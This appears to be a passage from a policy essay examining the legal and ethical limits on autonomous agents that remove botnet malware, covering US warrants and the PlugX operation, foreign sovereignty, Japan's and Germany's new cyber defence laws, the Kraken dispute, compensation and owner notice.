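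Motive can still influence whether prosecutors bring a case. In 2022 the Justice Department told them not to charge good-faith security research, which it defined to include correcting flaws in ways designed to avoid harm. But the policy only guides prosecutors' discretion and doesn't authorise anyone to access another person's device.

The statute exempts "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective and intelligence activity by American police and intelligence agencies. The exemption does not itself authorise any activity, so the FBI still needs a warrant. Military operations have a separate legal basis. Keromytis told bidders that HACCS would go to partners who already had the legal authority to use it.

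### How one warrant came to cover thousands of devices

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a search warrant to be based on probable cause and to describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure determines which judge can issue one. Until 2016, a federal magistrate judge could generally authorise searches only in their own district. The Justice Department argued that acting against a large botnet could therefore require up to 94 separate applications.

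The change began in 2013, when a judge refused to let the FBI hack a computer whose location was unknown, partly because Rule 41 did not allow it. Lerner (2016) reports in *A Warrant to Hack* that the Justice Department proposed amendments five months later, covering both computers whose location was hidden and malware that affected computers in many districts.

The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2015) received 44 written comments on the amendment, most of them hostile. Critics objected that warrants for remote searches could not describe their targets precisely enough, and that the searches might reach computers abroad and raised questions that Congress should decide. The committee replied that the amendment only settled which judge could hear an application, and that judges would still apply the Fourth Amendment case by case. One member voted against the amendment, arguing that judges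 would rule on core questions of privacy without hearing from the other side.

The botnet provision, which took effect in 2016, lets one judge authorise remote searches in an investigation of computer damage if the computers "have been damaged without authorization" and are in five or more districts. The rule refers to searching devices and to seizing or copying information. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, from the PlugX case, treats deleting the malware as seizing it. Changing a router's firewall is harder to describe as a seizure, but judges have approved such changes too.

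### Could a warrant cover an agent that chooses its own steps?

The PlugX warrant did not name the devices, but it listed each step of the deletion. No warrant could list a self-directing agent's steps in advance.

One can reasonably argue that a warrant could still cover it. The Fourth Amendment requires a description of places and things, and the Supreme Court held in *Dalia v. United States* (1979) that a warrant need not specify exactly how officers will carry it out. Police searching a house, for example, decide which drawer to open first. A judge could attach a list of permitted actions to the warrant, so that the agent would choose only among actions the judge had seen. The judge could also require a log and set an expiry time.

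The opposing argument is that an officer can explain a choice in court and recognise an unexpected danger. In the PlugX case, an FBI agent could swear that one tested command did not affect legitimate functions, but nobody could honestly swear that about thousands of untested command sequences. *Dalia* left courts free to judge afterwards whether a search was reasonable, but that helps little if the owner never learns what the autonomous agent did.

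Rule 41's botnet provision covers only damaged computers. If an agent goes through a clean router or storage device to reach an infected camera, the provision covers the camera but apparently not the clean device. The government would need another legal basis for entering that device, and might again have to apply for warrants in every district.

A warrant also requires probable cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) describes this as a fair probability, which can be less than an even chance, and notes that the Supreme Court has declined to define it as a percentage. In the earlier example, 16% of the devices flagged by the 95% detector were infected, which looks like a weak basis for entering all of them. With the better detector, 91% of the flagged devices were infected, which should be enough. The PlugX operation did not have this problem because the infected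 computers contacted the server themselves.

A judge could therefore plausibly approve an agent that chose among a few tested actions on devices already shown to be infected. A warrant for an agent that explored the rest of a home would be much harder to defend. No published US warrant covers either case.

Warrants of this kind also generally last only 14 days, so keeping an agent on a device to keep out new implants would require repeated renewals.

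### Devices in other countries

Most botnet devices are outside the United States, as Keromytis noted. An American warrant gives the FBI no authority under another country's law. The exemption for American agencies applies only to the American statute, so an autonomous agent that entered a camera in Brazil could break Brazilian law.

Governments also disagree about whether one state breaks international law merely by entering a computer in another. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's Attorney General, argued that no specific rule prohibited this beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. In 2019 France's armed forces ministry took the stricter view that an unauthorised intrusion into French systems could itself breach French sovereignty.

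Others judge an operation by its effects. By that test, quietly stopping an implant might be lawful, while disabling thousands of cameras would not be. A fault in the agent could therefore make a lawful operation unlawful, and the operators could not be sure beforehand whether that would happen.

The PlugX campaign avoided most of this dispute by leaving the decision to each country, an approach Aimé and Meslay called "sovereign disinfection". The Paris prosecutor's office and French police supervised the work, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

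National consent is slow to obtain and incomplete, since only ten countries went ahead. It also answers only the objection about sovereignty, because a government can waive that objection without any device owner's agreement.

Such an arrangement would be harder to apply to a removal agent than to a fixed command, because an agent that moved from a camera to its maker's cloud service might cross a border during a removal. The agent would need a way to recognise this before acting.

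### What Japan and Germany now allow

Japan has gone further than the United States in creating a specific legal power for this kind of intervention. Its parliament passed active cyber defence legislation in 2025, and the government put the programme into operation on 1 October 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). Police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, can now enter servers and delete harmful programs when they detect signs of an attack.

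The Japanese bill described in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025) requires specially designated police officers to get approval from an independent commission before entering a computer, but in an emergency they can act first and notify the commission afterwards. If the computer is abroad, they must consult the foreign minister beforehand. For a sophisticated foreign attack on government or critical infrastructure, the prime minister can bring in the Self-Defense Forces with approval from the independent commission and the National Public Safety Commission, subject to the same emergency exception.

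The police power could reach an innocent owner's device. The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's outline of the bill, *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律案要綱*, applies it to computers that send harmful traffic, as an infected camera does. The officer can order the computer's administrator to take measures or can take them directly, but only if there is an urgent need to prevent serious harm to life, health or property. One camera would rarely meet that test by itself, though a botnet attacking a power company might.

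In its 2025 guidelines for these operations, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針*, Japan's National Security Council expects action against computers abroad because most attacks on Japan come from there. Consulting Japan's foreign minister is a check on diplomatic risk but does not secure the other country's consent.

Japan Press Weekly objects that police can enter servers without a court warrant. The independent commission partly addresses this objection, but the emergency exception could weaken that safeguard, since most uses of the power will by definition be urgent. New powers to collect and act on communications data do not start until 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026).

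Germany is following suit. The Bundestag, its lower house, passed a bill on 12 November 2026 that gives security agencies a legal mandate for "active cyber defence", according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag gibt Sicherheitsbehörden neue Cyberabwehr-Befugnisse* (2026). The upper house has since approved it. The agencies are the Federal Office for Information Security, the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, according to Schebitz's *Aktive Cyberabwehr* (2026).

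### Could private companies act?

American companies can already go to court to disrupt botnets. According to the Congressional Research Service, Microsoft obtained a court order against the Trickbot botnet in 2020, relying on the computer misuse statute, intellectual property law and other civil claims. Such orders are useful against command servers, but they do not give a company a general right to enter the infected computers.

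Members of Congress have proposed going further. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019 but never passed, would have given hacking victims a defence to prosecution for some intrusions into an attacker's computers. A House bill introduced in 2025, which is not known to have become law, would let the president commission private parties to act against cybercriminals, as governments once licensed privateers.

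Neither idea fits botnets well, because the proposals are aimed at attackers and the owner of an infected camera is another victim. Keromytis told a bidder that HACCS drew no meaningful distinction between the owners of "target" and third-party networks. That may be reasonable for engineers, since the device is the same either way, but a law that permits retaliation against a criminal does not justify risking a bystander's property.

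### The Kraken dispute

Researchers have argued about this since well before HACCS. In 2008 Pedram Amini and Cody Pierce, of the security company TippingPoint, worked out how computers in the Kraken botnet communicated. They set up a server that tens of thousands of infected computers contacted, and could have used it to send an update that removed the malware. Their colleague Dave Endler objected that the update might crash a computer that was keeping someone alive, and TippingPoint left the infections in place.

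In *A Case Study in Ethical Decision Making Regarding Remote Mitigation of Botnets* (2010), Dittrich, Leder and Werner examined the general problem using two other botnets, Storm and Conficker. They asked how a clean-up would affect owners, other researchers and police investigations, and what emergency might justify a clean-up that would otherwise be wrong, but they deliberately gave no verdict. Dittrich later helped to write the Menlo Report (2012), which sets out ethical principles for computer research. These include respecting the people affected, weighing benefits against harms, distributing both fairly and respecting the law.

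Presumed consent is a more persuasive reason to clean a device when its owner can't be found or the internet provider refuses to help. Supporters can argue that most people would want malware gone, and that doctors treat unconscious patients on a similar basis. But doctors presume consent because they can't ask, while an internet provider often can ask its customers. In the quarantine trial, most customers cleaned up after they were told. Presumed consent doesn't cover entering a clean device, because its owner has nothing to gain.

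A better argument for intervention is that the infected camera is harming other people. A neighbour may be justified in forcing a door to turn off a tap that is flooding the flat below. Disabling one camera barely reduces the attack, so the operation has to be judged as a whole. In the earlier example of a $1 million attack, the benefit was about twice the expected cost at the higher risk, but the cost fell on people who did not cause the attack. The argument is much stronger if the botnet is attacking a hospital and nothing else will stop it in time.

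A serious reply to Endler's objection is that leaving Kraken on a life-support computer is also dangerous, because the botnet's operator can change or crash the machine at any time. But the cleaner would add another risk without knowing what harm it could cause.

Even if very few infected devices are critical, cleaning up a large botnet may disrupt one of them. Suppose one device in 100,000 protects someone's life, so a botnet of 500,000 includes five. If each has a 1.08% risk of disruption, the chance of disrupting at least one is about 5%. If all five are unusual models that the agent misidentifies, and the risk for each is 5%, the chance rises to about 23%. These figures are invented, but they show why an average failure rate is a poor guide when the devices whose failure would do the most harm are also the hardest to recognise. This objection doesn't rule out every clean-up, but it counts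 heavily against a method that can crash the device and much less against one that only cuts off the implant's operator.

### Who pays for a broken camera?

The owner would probably pay in most cases. The routes to compensation depend on who broke the device.

| Who caused the damage | Possible claim by an American owner | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Private group without permission | Sue under the computer misuse statute or for ordinary civil wrongs | Finding the group, and the statute's minimum loss |
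| US agency with a warrant | Claim against the government for negligence | Exceptions for official discretion |
| Foreign government | Sue in a US court | Usually immune if it acted from abroad |
| Manufacturer that left the flaw | Product or consumer law | The computer misuse statute excludes negligent design |

Under the U.S. Code, an owner suing a private group must generally show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The Code expressly lets only the government count losses from related conduct on other computers, so the owner of one $100 camera would struggle to reach the minimum. The minimum does not apply if the conduct interferes with medical care, injures someone or threatens public safety. Owners must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

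Lawful action by a US agency does not violate that statute, so the owner would have to use the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some negligence claims against the government. The Act excludes claims over many decisions that involve official judgement. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), a family whose house the FBI had raided by mistake was still disputing the Act's limits more than seven years after the raid. An agent that entered the wrong camera could lead to a similar dispute over far less money. The Act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, so the owners of most botnet devices could not use it.

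Governments could fix much of this cheaply. Paying $100 for each of the roughly 5,400 cameras that an agent might break in a botnet of 500,000 would cost $540,000, less than 1% of the combined face value of the known HACCS contracts. A promise to pay would also give operators a reason to look for failures. The $100 would not cover a missed alarm or an injury, which could cost far more. Neither the FBI's PlugX affidavit nor the Justice Department's announcement of Masquerade mentions compensation.

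### What owners are told

An owner can't claim for damage without knowing about the entry. Rule 41 requires "reasonable efforts" to give the owner a copy of the warrant and a receipt for what was taken. Critics warned the Advisory Committee that owners might get no notice at all under this standard. The committee kept the wording because an officer searching remotely can't leave a paper copy behind.

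Judges can delay notice to owners if it would endanger the operation. The delay normally lasts no more than 30 days after the search, though the facts can justify longer, as they did with PlugX. After that, the FBI usually relies on internet providers to notify the owners. When households share an IP address, the provider needs detailed records and the exact time of the connection to find the right customer.

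Notice is owed to the person whose property was searched, whether or not it was infected. An operation that entered every device flagged by the 95% detector would owe notices to the owners of 49,500 clean devices as well as 9,500 infected ones. A useful notice would state when the agent entered, what it changed, how to reverse the change and where to report a fault. Without instructions for reversing the change or reporting a fault, an owner whose camera failed the next day would probably replace it.
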